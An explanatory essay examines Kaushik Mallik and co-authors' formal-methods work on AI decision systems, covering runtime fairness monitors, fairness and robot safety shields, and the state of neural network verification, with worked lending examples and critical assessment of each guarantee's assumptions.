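# Kaushik Mallik on formal guarantees for AI decision systems

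## What Mallik argues about guarantees for AI systems

Kaushik Mallik, a computer scientist at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, applies formal methods to systems with machine-learned parts. Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish how software will behave. Mallik did a doctorate on control software for robots, cars and similar machines at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, then researched bias in automated decisions at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Mallik's main aim now, according to a personal home page, is design principles for making AI "safe and trustworthy".

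Mallik and various co-authors argue that large learned components are hard to verify in full, but that engineers can still get guarantees by checking or correcting a component's decisions while it runs. The programs that do this are small enough for their designers to prove properties of them.

### Terms, with a bank as the example

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learned classifier to accept or refuse loan applications from members of two ethnic groups. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, use a case like this to explain several definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the two groups at nearly equal rates. Equal opportunity requires nearly equal acceptance rates among the qualified applicants in each group, here meaning those who would repay on time.

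Decisions can satisfy equal opportunity while violating demographic parity. For example, a bank might have 100 applicants from each group. In group A, 60 would repay, and the bank accepts 45 of them and 5 who would not. In group B, 40 would repay, and the bank accepts 30 of them and 5 who would not. The overall acceptance rates are 50% and 35%, which violates demographic parity, but the bank accepts 75% of the people who would repay in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. A promise of "fairness" therefore means little until someone specifies which requirement it refers to.

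A specification is a requirement precise enough for an algorithm to check or enforce. For demographic parity, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, use the condition

|n_A1 / n_A − n_B1 / n_B| ≤ κ after T decisions,

where n_A counts the applicants from group A and n_A1 those among them whom the bank accepted, and likewise for B. The bias threshold κ is the largest gap the specification permits, and the horizon T is the number of decisions after which someone assesses it. With κ = 0.1 and T = 200, the bank above fails.

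Static verification proves, before the bank deploys the classifier, that it meets the specification in every case allowed by a mathematical model of the classifier and its applicants. Runtime verification checks the specification applicant by applicant while the classifier operates. A monitor is a program that does this by reporting on the gap so far after each decision, without changing any decisions. A shield receives each proposed decision before the applicant does and replaces it when the specification would otherwise be at risk, for instance by accepting a borderline applicant from group B whom the classifier would have refused. Designers usually obtain a shield through correct-by-construction synthesis, in which an algorithm uses a model and a specification to compute a component that provably meets the specification on that model. Monitors and shields both treat the classifier as a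 black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internal workings are unknown or unused.

### Mallik's stated position

In *On Correct CPS Systems*, an interview with Könighofer (2023), Mallik said that learned components are replacing handwritten code and that this has "made any kind of formal analysis of systems more difficult". The interview appeared on the blog of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that had just given Mallik its dissertation award. In the same answer, Mallik called the field's progress "remarkable". The examples included shields and the verification of control loops that contain neural networks, so Mallik does not regard static verification as hopeless.

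On bias, Mallik told Könighofer that most existing work relies on static measures, which require knowledge of the system and are vulnerable to uncertainties that arise while it runs. He called runtime monitors "complementary" to these measures. The project page *algorithmic fairness in AI* also describes runtime algorithms as a complement to methods for training fair classifiers, and says outsiders can use them as trusted third-party "fairness watchdogs". *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same phrase and explains that monitors can be trusted because they don't depend on how the monitored system was built. A bank's regulator could therefore run one without the bank's help.

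In a second interview, IMDEA Software's *Kaushik Mallik* (2024), Mallik said that the monitors need no knowledge of the system they monitor. The joint papers support a slightly weaker claim. The monitors in the 2025 paper by Henzinger and colleagues don't require knowledge of the system's internals, but they rely on the assumption that it behaves as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state.

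Neither in these interviews nor on the personal pages does Mallik discuss catastrophic AI risk, regulation or the alignment of language models.

### The argument for shields

The fullest version of the argument opens a joint paper on robot navigation, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The learned component there is a controller, a program that picks a machine's next action, and the specification names a set of safe states that the machine must never leave. The reasoning has four premises:

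1. Most methods for verifying learned controllers either do not scale to the size and complexity of the component or do not cover safety over unlimited time.
2. All of these methods need the component's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and a third party that built the component may withhold them.
3. A shield needs only a small model of the system, restricted to what matters for safety, so computing one is usually cheaper than verifying the whole.
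4. The computation treats the learned component as a black box, so its size and its secrecy stop mattering.

Corsi and colleagues conclude from these that shielding is a promising route to a guarantee. This conclusion is modest, and it changes what the guarantee covers. Successful verification establishes a fact about the controller itself, whereas shielding establishes one about the controller and shield together, so the controller may be as bad as it was before. The difference may not matter to a loan applicant, but it will matter to an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier has learned something foolish.

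Premise 3 also assumes that somebody has a model that accurately captures the environment. According to the abstract of a lecture on shielding at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, this is the method's central assumption. Premises 1 and 2 concern the rival method, and there is a good deal of evidence on both.

### How far verification of neural networks reaches

The theoretical difficulty comes from how neural networks compute. In a common design, each node adds up weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If an analyst knew which of the two each node does, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But n nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete,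 which means no known algorithm handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

That result concerns the worst case, and the same paper showed that verification can be easier in practice. Its algorithm lets nodes break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated repairs of a node fail. Katz and colleagues ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, at a time when dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The algorithm was slow, taking about 110 hours of computing in total to prove one property on 41 of the networks and running out of time on the other four.

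Nine years on, the tools are far better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report on thirteen of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in the set was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so "does not scale" is out of date as a remark about size alone.

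Many of the image problems involve checking whether any tiny change to a single picture's pixels could change its label, so a proof covers only that picture and tiny variations of it. One benchmark is devoted to vision transformers, image networks of the type behind many current AI systems. Its two networks have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, because the people who proposed it made them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify. For text, the tools check a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes numerical summaries of sentences as input. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces those summaries. The success rate also partly reflects selection, since the competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track.

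The best tool still fails to answer some harder questions of the same narrow kind. One benchmark in the competition comes from six image classifiers that their designers trained to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these classifiers unanswered. On the network where it did worst, it left 14% unanswered.

Guarantees over unlimited time, the other half of premise 1, are harder still. Checking one region of inputs involves a single pass through the network, whereas a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. To cover every future step, a tool has to prove something like invariance, meaning that from any state in a chosen safe set, the next state is also in that set. The competition's *cersyve* benchmark tests invariance on networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for machines whose state takes two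 to six numbers to describe. A related benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters, tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Proofs exist for very large networks and for unlimited time, but in this competition the two kinds of proof concern different networks, whose sizes differ by several orders of magnitude. Premise 1 holds on that point, and Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

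How long it will stand is harder to judge. The runner-up in 2026, a tool named Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. If good verifiers can now be written that quickly, the gap may narrow faster than the record since 2017 suggests. The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed entrant as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check.

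Premise 2 holds up well as a point of logic, because black-box access can reveal a fault but can't rule one out without further assumptions. The competition's proofs start from a file that contains the network's weights, but one entrant, SobolBox, uses only inputs and outputs. It samples the network and searches near its extreme values for a violation. Any violation it finds is real. If it finds none, it may still report that the property holds, but its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

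Whether the premise matters depends on who is checking the classifier. A bank that trained its own has the parameters, but a bank that bought one or an outside auditor may not. Fairness is hard to guarantee even with the parameters, because the acceptance gap depends on who applies as well as on how the classifier treats them, and nobody has an exact model of next year's applicants. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023), an earlier joint paper, objects to static methods because the system model may be unavailable. That objection seems to me strongest when "system" includes the applicants.

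Unlike runtime methods, static verification can find a fault before the system makes any real decisions. For example, one property of the drone networks required that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left", the network either repeat that advice or report no conflict. After about 11 hours, Katz and colleagues found an input on which the network did neither. There had already been signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. A monitor in the bank would have reported a comparable fault only after the bank had refused real people. A shield could have blocked the bad decisions, but the fault would still be in the classifier. These differences are a good reason to accept Mallik's description of the methods as complementary.

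### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The joint papers attach the word "guarantee" to claims of quite different strength.

A monitor's guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that its estimate is correct. Suppose that after 10,000 loan decisions the monitor reports a gap between 0.10 and 0.20, with a stated probability of 95%. Henzinger and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about the system, that an interval produced this way contains the true value with at least the stated probability. The guarantee concerns only the accuracy of the report, so it holds even if the bank is grossly unfair.

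Cano and colleagues require a fairness shield with a fixed horizon to end every possible sequence of T decisions, however unlikely, with a gap of at most κ. A method that is fair only on average can still give one quarter's applicants a biased set of decisions. The shield's guarantee does not depend on an accurate forecast of who will apply, because the gap is calculated by counting final decisions, and the shield makes those decisions. A poor forecast can make the shield overrule the classifier more than necessary, but the gap will still be within κ at the horizon, though it may exceed κ before then.

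For robots and other physical machines, the claim is that the system keeps a rule on every run of an assumed model. Corsi and colleagues describe the machine by a function f that gives its next state from its current state, the chosen action and a disturbance drawn from a fixed set. Their shield keeps the machine inside the safe states for every learned controller and every permitted disturbance, provided that the machine starts in a state the shield covers. If a real floor is more slippery than the permitted disturbances allow for, the theorem does not apply to the robot on it. Mallik told IMDEA Software that the correctness of such control software depends on the assumed model, and that the real machine "almost always" departs from it somewhere. Existing remedies mostly require engineers to set a bound on the modelling error in advance. Mallik considers this impractical in many real uses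 and has named it as a problem for the new group in Madrid to work on.

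## Monitors that estimate bias while a system is running

The proof behind a monitor's interval depends on assumptions about the process that produces the decisions. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, a conference paper from 2023, treat the bank and its applicants together as one random process and assume that it is a Markov chain. Such a chain has a finite list of states and, for each pair of states i and j, a fixed transition probability M_ij, the chance of moving to j from i. Formally,

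P(next state is j | current state is i, and the whole earlier history) = M_ij,

so the history makes no difference once the current state is known.

In the lending example, each round begins in a start state. The chain moves to a state for the applicant's group, then to "granted" or "refused" and, if the loan is granted, to "repaid" or "defaulted". The monitor is given the list of states and observes each one as it occurs, but it isn't given the transition probabilities. The authors note that the Markov assumption rules out changes in the decision-maker over time, for example through retraining.

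A fairness property is then an arithmetic expression over the transition probabilities. If p_A is the probability of moving from "applicant from group A" to "granted", and p_B the same for group B, demographic parity asks for p_A − p_B to be close to zero. Equal opportunity is harder to express, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The authors use Bayes' rule to rewrite the acceptance rate among group A's creditworthy members as

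p_A × (share of A's granted loans that A's borrowers repay) ÷ (share of all A's applicants who would repay).

The monitor can estimate the first two quantities from its observations. The authors assume that the last is a known constant for each group, so an outside auditor would have to get it from another source.

### From counts to an interval

After each event, the monitor updates its counts of how often the chain has visited the state it just left and how often it has taken this transition. To estimate p_A − p_B, the monitor pairs an applicant from A with one from B and subtracts the second outcome from the first, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and its expected value is exactly p_A − p_B. The monitor averages these differences and computes an error margin from the number of pairs.

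Applicants don't arrive in pairs, and storing every unmatched outcome could take unlimited memory, so the monitor keeps only totals. Under the Markov assumption, the outcomes for one group are independent and have the same distribution, so their order carries no information. The monitor can therefore draw a random order whenever it needs one.

The following illustration is simpler than the published algorithm. It assumes independent decisions and a number of applicants per group, n, that the auditor fixes in advance. Suppose the bank accepts 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to fall from its expected value. For one group's acceptance rate, the error is at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor splits the 5% error probability between the groups,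 so δ = 0.025 for each, and adds the two margins:

gap = (0.60 − 0.50) ± 2 × √(ln(2/0.025) / 2n).

With 100 people per group, the result is 0.10 ± 0.296, so the auditor can't tell which group the bank favours. With 10,000 per group, it is 0.10 ± 0.030, which would show a violation if the bias threshold κ were 0.05 but would be inconclusive if κ were 0.1.

An earlier fairness monitor by Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky combines separate intervals in this way. Pairing avoids the split and gives ±0.272 and ±0.027 on the same data. The improvement is larger for expressions with many terms. Henzinger and colleagues describe their estimates as "always at least as accurate" as the earlier ones, but their plotted comparison sums transitions out of a single state. When two groups differ greatly in size, pairing leaves most of the larger group's data unused. With 100 applicants from A and 10,000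 from B, it still gives ±0.272, while separate intervals give ±0.163.

### Frequentist and Bayesian versions

The monitor described so far is frequentist. It treats the transition probabilities as fixed but unknown, and treats the arrival of applicants and the bank's decisions as random. "95%" means that if the same bank ran many times, at least 95% of the intervals computed at a given point would contain its true gap.

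The Bayesian monitor starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the transition probabilities before any data arrive. It updates this distribution after each event and reports an interval around the new average. Given the prior and the observed decisions, the gap lies in a 95% interval with probability at least 95%, where the probability reflects uncertainty about the bank rather than the data.

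The choice of prior can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the bank has accepted 60 of 100 applicants from group A. A uniform prior, which favours no acceptance rate over another, gives an estimate of 61/102, or about 0.60. A prior equivalent to 1,000 earlier applicants, 900 of them accepted, gives 960/1,100, or about 0.87. A good prior makes the estimate converge faster than the frequentist one, but in the paper's experiments the Bayesian intervals varied drastically with the prior and often missed the true value. The authors argue that calling these outputs wrong would be misleading, since from the Bayesian perspective there is only a distribution over possible values. That is a fair account of Bayesian statistics, but the Bayesian version is a poor choice for a third-party watchdog, because a bank and its regulator may well disagree about the prior. The group's combined account,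 published in 2025, includes only frequentist monitors.

### One chosen time or all times together

An auditor who checks the bank once, after 10,000 applicants per group, needs the interval to be right at that moment. A regulator who watches the output continuously, and acts the first time an interval excludes zero, needs every interval to be right. Henzinger and colleagues define both guarantees in the 2025 paper. A monitor is pointwise sound if

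for every time t, P(the interval at t contains the true value) ≥ 1 − δ,

and uniformly sound if

P(for every time t, the interval at t contains the true value) ≥ 1 − δ.

The authors consider a monitor that applies Hoeffding's inequality after each toss of a fair coin. The monitor is pointwise sound, but over an infinite run, with probability 1, it gives a wrong interval at least once. By the same reasoning, a regulator using such a monitor to watch a fair bank for long enough would eventually see a false alarm.

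The three 2023 papers prove only the pointwise guarantee. This includes *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, which uses the term "anytime guarantees", although statisticians usually reserve that term for the uniform kind. The 2025 paper adds uniformly sound monitors, whose intervals are wider. In the worked example with 10,000 pairs, its formula gives ±0.062 instead of ±0.027. The wider interval still excludes zero, so continuous monitoring makes the estimate less precise here but doesn't change the conclusion.

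### Tests on simulated banks and colleges

The 2023 experiments used two examples from earlier research. In the first, a bank lends to two groups. In the second, a college announces a cutoff grade, and qualified students pay for private tuition if they need it to reach the cutoff. The property of interest in the college example is the social burden, the average amount a qualified student spends, which should be close to zero.

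Henzinger and colleagues wrote each example as a Markov chain and simulated one long run of it in one thread of a program, while the monitor ran in another and received each new state as it occurred. They used a 2017 laptop. The average time per update, and the number of registers (stored values) each monitor needed, were as follows:

| Example and property | Frequentist | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
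| Biased bank, demographic parity | 13.0 µs, 15 registers | 29.3 µs, 17 registers |
| Fair bank, equal opportunity | 21.6 µs, 29 registers | 31.0 µs, 27 registers |
| College, social burden | 53.8 µs, 46 registers | 184.6 µs, 102 registers |

All of these times are well under a millisecond, so the monitors are fast enough to use on real decisions. The frequentist intervals, at 95% confidence and averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values, which is good evidence that the program delivers the guarantee proved in the theorem. The simulated banks were built as Markov chains, so the results don't show whether a real bank behaves like one.

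### Systems that change

A bank's lending decisions can change the population it serves. If it lends to many people in a disadvantaged group who then default, their credit scores fall and the group is worse off, even if each round of decisions satisfied equal opportunity. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor for this problem in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*. It estimates the current difference in average credit score between the disadvantaged group and the other group, and it allows the bank to change its policy at any time.

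The paper's example is a coin whose bias moves by a known amount after each toss, up after heads and down after tails. Averaging the tosses would mix different biases, so the monitor subtracts from each toss the total shift that came before it, averages the results to estimate the original bias, and adds back the total shift so far to get the current bias. For the bank, the shift comes from a "change function", which the monitor must have in advance. For example, a repayment might raise the borrower's score by one point, and so raise the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The lending monitor also assumes that each applicant is a random draw from the population, which would not hold if people with poor scores stopped applying.

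This monitor took an average of 3 µs per update on traces from an existing simulator. It showed that a bank that maximised its own reward became fairer in the long run than one that enforced equal opportunity in each decision. In a second test, a program divided limited attention among several locations to discover incidents. The monitor compared the chances of discovery at two of the locations and took 28 µs per update.

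This extension can't track the acceptance gap if the bank retrains its classifier and acceptance rates shift by an unknown amount, because no available change function describes the shift.

### Systems that the monitor sees only in part

An outside monitor may observe an applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. If applicants arrive independently and the classifier is fixed, the missing score is not a problem, because the group and decision form a Markov chain on their own. In other cases, hidden state may carry over from one applicant to the next, so the observed sequence need not be a Markov chain even if the full process is.

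*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* handles such cases with stronger assumptions. The chain must already have settled into its long-run behaviour when monitoring begins, and it must not move in a fixed cycle. The monitor also needs an upper bound on the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. The paper argues that the first assumption is reasonable for a system that has been running for a long time.

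Monitoring a system with hidden states can require an enormous amount of data. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the authors used a cautious bound of about 170,590 steps on the mixing time. After some 700 million steps, the central estimate had almost converged, but the guaranteed interval still ran from −1 to 1, so it gave an auditor no information. Getting the error in demographic parity down to 0.1 would take about 10¹² observations, or more than 2,700 years at a million a day. The authors attribute this to the loose bound and to division, which magnifies errors. The method did much better on a smaller example with a tighter bound. For now, the guarantee for hidden states is of little practical use without a good bound.

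In the 2025 paper, Henzinger and colleagues also redefine the property being estimated as the long-run average of the run that actually occurs. This can differ from the average over all possible runs. Suppose someone chooses at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin for ever. The process is fair on average over the choice of coin, but every actual run is heavily biased. The new definition seems right for people who are subject to the decisions of one particular bank. The monitor for partly hidden systems still needs the assumptions about mixing and long-run behaviour.

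### Similar people, different decisions

All of these monitors compare groups, so they can miss a bank that treats two nearly identical applicants differently. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), which Mallik co-authored with Gupta and Henzinger, addresses this problem. Its monitor raises an alarm when it detects that two similar past inputs led to dissimilar outputs. For each new applicant, the monitor has to find the earlier applicants within a fixed distance. This is a known search problem, but it lacked good methods for data arriving one item at a time. The paper compares several monitors in a tool called Clemont on standard benchmarks and reports that they were effective at detecting violations.

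An alarm of this kind identifies two actual decisions, so it requires no assumption about probabilities. It still depends on a definition of "similar", on which a bank and a rejected applicant might disagree. The absence of an alarm shows only that no such pair has appeared so far.

### How much a monitor has to know

The monitors work without access to the classifier's internals or the transition probabilities, but their proofs rely on other assumptions about the system, so Mallik's remark to IMDEA Software that they need no knowledge of it is only partly true. The basic monitor requires a fixed Markov chain with visible states and, for equal opportunity, known repayment rates. The monitor for changing systems requires the change function, and the monitor for hidden states requires the bound on the mixing time. Henzinger and colleagues write at the start of their paper that their monitors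 need no assumption about the system model, but acknowledge in the conclusion that the monitors require at least partial information about how the system changes.

When the assumed structure is wrong, the monitor still gives a narrow interval. Suppose the bank accepts 50% of group A all year. It accepts 70% of group B until July, when retraining lowers that rate to 30%. If equal numbers apply in each half of the year, both groups have an overall rate of 50%, and the monitor reports a gap close to zero. The gap was actually 20 percentage points all year, in B's favour before July and against B afterwards. The interval correctly describes the year's average but not the classifier now in use.

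Dependence between decisions is a separate problem, because it can make the calculated margin of error too small. If the bank gave the same answer to everyone in each batch of 100 applicants, 10,000 people per group would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The calculation in the worked example would give a margin of ±0.030 when the data justify only ±0.296. The published algorithm doesn't check for either problem, so somebody who knows how the bank operates has to judge whether the assumptions hold. This weakens the case for a watchdog that works entirely without the bank's help but doesn't defeat it, since a regulator could require the bank to disclose when it retrains.

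Even with the right assumptions, it takes time to gather evidence of bias. In the worked example, an auditor would need 877 people per group before the interval around an observed gap of 0.10 excluded zero. By then the bank would have refused about 88 members of group B whom it would have accepted at group A's rate. Fairness shields are meant to intervene before such refusals accumulate.

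## Shields that override decisions to keep a rule

Fairness shields adapt safety shields, an older technique for keeping machines out of dangerous states. A safety shield must block actions that cause an immediate crash, and it must also keep the machine out of states where no safe action is left. A car speeding towards a wall may already be in such a state.

### Computing a safety shield

The standard algorithm works by elimination. It starts with every state that the specification allows, and discards any state from which no action is sure to lead to another state in the set. A discarded state may have been the only way out of some other state, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing more drops out. If S is the current set, and F(x, u) contains every state that action u might lead to from state x, each pass keeps

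{x in S : for some action u, F(x, u) ⊆ S}.

The shield then permits an action only if all its possible results lie in the final set.

Suppose a machine has three states besides a crash. State 3 always leads to a crash, state 2 can move to 1 or 3, and state 1 can stay put. The algorithm's first pass discards state 3 and its second discards nothing, so the final set is {1, 2}. The shield must therefore block the move from 2 to 3, although 3 is not itself a crash. If wheel slip sometimes sent the machine from 2 to 3 when it tried to move to 1, the algorithm would discard state 2 as well. The shield could then protect only a machine that started in state 1.

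Real machines have infinitely many states. Corsi and colleagues divide them into a grid of cells and overestimate where each action might lead from each cell. The overestimate preserves the guarantee, but the algorithm may discard some safe states. A finer grid usually discards fewer safe states but takes longer to process. When the shield overrides the controller, it substitutes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. That action may be a poor choice in the long run, and Corsi and colleagues describe finding the best substitute as an open problem.

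### Obstacles that appear along the way

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles only as it approaches them, so its set of safe states keeps changing. Computing a new shield at every step is slow, and there are too many possible arrangements of obstacles to prepare a shield for each one in advance. Even the coarsest grid in the paper divides the robot's field of view into 20 × 20 = 400 cells, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

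The dynamic shield needs only 400 computations in advance, one for each cell that an obstacle might occupy. When the robot sees obstacles in two cells, the program takes the two matching shields and permits only the actions that both permit. This can leave the robot with no action, because one shield may permit only a left turn where the other permits only a right turn. The program therefore runs the elimination again on the combined shield. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

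Obstacles may also lie just out of sight, so the shield treats everything beyond the field of view as a wall. If no new shield covers the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one. Corsi and colleagues prove that a robot starting in a covered state never collides and always has a permitted action, given the assumed dynamics and stationary obstacles.

They tested the method on a simulated vehicle whose learned controller knew the whole map, using 70 random tasks for each of three grid sizes. The advance computation took between 3 and 19 minutes. Updating the shield at each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, and on the finest grid this was up to five times faster than recomputing it. There were no collisions, as the proof guarantees for a simulation that obeys the assumed dynamics.

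However, the robots sometimes got stuck, since a rule against collisions doesn't require progress. Shield updates may also be too slow outside the simulator. Each simulated step represented 0.1 seconds of movement, so a real robot moving at that pace could not wait seconds for each update. It would have to slow down or rely on its old shield in the meantime.

### Fairness shields

A collision breaks the robot's rule at once, whereas a fairness rule with a fixed horizon applies only to the totals after T decisions, so the shield has some choice about when to intervene. Cano and colleagues assign a penalty to each override. Their algorithm finds a shield with the lowest expected penalty among all those that keep the gap within κ at the horizon on every possible sequence.

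It does so by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end. Let v be the lowest expected cost still to come. After T decisions, v is 0 if the gap is at most κ and infinite otherwise. At any earlier point,

v = Σ P(x) × min(v after agreeing, c + v after overriding),

where the sum runs over every possible next input x. An input consists of the applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost c of overriding it.

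The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with T. For demographic parity, though, v depends only on how many people from each of the two groups have applied and how many of them the bank has accepted. The algorithm computes one value for each combination of these four counts, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to T⁴.

Take T = 10, κ = 0.1 and a cost of 1 per override. After nine decisions, the bank has accepted 3 of 5 applicants from group A and 2 of 4 from group B. The last input is equally likely to be any of these four:

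| Group and recommendation | Gap if the shield agrees | Gap if it overrides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accept | 4/6 − 2/4 = 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| A, refuse | 3/6 − 2/4 = 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| B, accept | 3/5 − 3/5 = 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, refuse | 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

The shield must override in the first and last rows, so v = (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

The algorithm uses such values to decide earlier cases. Suppose that after eight decisions the bank has accepted 3 of 5 applicants from A and 1 of 3 from B, and the ninth applicant is from B. A refusal would leave B at 1 of 4, and no final decision could then bring the gap down to 0.1. The value after a refusal is therefore infinite, so the shield has to accept this applicant.

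### Tests on four datasets

Cano and colleagues trained classifiers on four standard datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. They used one ordinary training method and four designed to reduce bias, and set κ between 0.05 and 0.2. The horizon was 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. Computing a shield took at most about 1.5 seconds.

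Across 30 simulated runs, the unshielded classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. In these runs, the classifiers with fixed-horizon shields never broke it.

The paper describes the resulting loss of accuracy as "small in most cases". This is fair for demographic parity. At κ = 0.1, the loss was below 4% on every dataset except Bank Marketing, where it ranged from 6.5% to 8.7%. For equal opportunity on German Credit, however, the loss exceeded 50% with all five training methods, whether the protected attribute was gender or age.

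The following table gives losses for the ordinary classifier at κ = 0.1. The last column, which I calculated from the paper's data, shows how much of its accuracy the classifier would lose if refusals replaced all its decisions.

| Dataset and attribute | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
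| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

The equal-opportunity losses are close to the accuracy lost by refusing everyone, which always satisfies the rule. This suggests that the shields often came close to refusing everyone, but the paper's tables don't include the acceptance rates needed to check this. The comparison assumes that the published losses are relative to the original accuracy. If they are percentage points instead, the shielded decisions were less accurate than refusing everyone.

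The poor results probably have two causes. The shield has to decide before anyone knows whether an applicant is qualified, so it must allow for both possibilities. The researchers also computed the shields from a crude forecast, in which the classifier accepts half of each group, and a better forecast might reduce the losses. A real bank would face a further problem, because the equal-opportunity shield requires later data on who was qualified, even among applicants who were refused.

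### Repeated reviews

A regulator may want the cumulative totals to be fair at the end of every quarter. Reusing a fixed-horizon shield each quarter doesn't always guarantee this. Suppose 1 applicant from A and 99 from B apply in one quarter, and the bank refuses them all. In the next quarter, 99 from A and 1 from B apply, and the bank accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the bank has accepted 99% of A and 1% of B.

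Cano and colleagues tested three designs. Static-Fair simply reuses the same shield, and its proof requires equal numbers from both groups in every period. Static-BW keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, which requires a minimum number of applicants from each group. Dynamic computes a new shield each period from the history so far, and requires enough applicants overall that single decisions can't move the rates too much. The last two stop intervening when their assumptions fail. The results, over ten periods of 50 decisions, were as follows:

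| Requirement | Shield | Assumption held | Fairness held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% |
| Demographic parity | Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Demographic parity | Dynamic | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-Fair | 0% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static-BW | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Equal opportunity | Dynamic | 49.8% | 100% |

Dynamic is clearly the best of the three, but its theorem covered only about half of the equal-opportunity cases. Static-Fair did well without a guarantee, since its assumption never held. The experimental results are good, but only Dynamic with demographic parity had a proof that applied in every case.

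### Overriding individuals to balance groups

One objection is that a fairness shield changes one person's result to correct a total that other people's results contributed to. In the worked example, the shield refuses the last applicant if they are from A and accepts them if they are from B, whatever the classifier recommended. Unusual orders of arrival make this worse. If the first nine applicants all came from A, the shield would have to accept all nine or refuse all nine. With any other split, a tenth applicant from B would break the limit whether the shield accepted or refused them.

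Cano and colleagues consider such orders rare in most applications. They also suggest raising the penalty for overrides when the classifier is confident, so that the shield mostly changes borderline cases. This is sensible, but their experiments used a constant penalty and so don't show how well the idea works. Another suggestion is to let the shield adjust recommendations and leave the final decision to a human expert. That would protect applicants from some arbitrary results, but the guarantee would no longer cover the final decisions, because the expert could depart from the shield's advice.

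Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, three of Mallik's four co-authors on the fairness shields, make a related complaint in a later paper, *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026). They object that shields intervene abruptly, doing nothing until the limit is near and then taking full control. Their alternative overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running total moves away from a chosen value.

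Suppose two companies should each get half of a website's advertising slots, but an algorithm picks company A 65% of the time. When A's share so far is 50%, an energy shield could replace A's advertisement with probability 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. A would then get about 50% of new slots (0.65 × 0.77). If A's share rose above 50%, the shield would intervene more often. In the long run, it would override 15% of all decisions.

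If the algorithm's rate stays fixed, the share converges to the target with probability 1, a long-run guarantee that the earlier shields lack. In the short run, the share stays within a tolerated range only with high probability, and the proof assumes that the algorithm's own rate lies in that range. The earlier fixed-horizon shield guarantees its limit with certainty and without that assumption.

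The new paper also compares the methods on 500 decisions at a time. Energy shields made about 25 overrides and ended with an average demographic-parity gap of 0.026, while Dynamic made about 6 and ended with a gap of 0.072. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Dynamic only had to meet a limit of 0.15, while the energy shield also aimed for 0.075. A bank that wanted to change as few individual results as possible might still prefer Dynamic. With random overrides, two identical applicants who arrive at the same point could also get different results.

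### Small risks and wrong models

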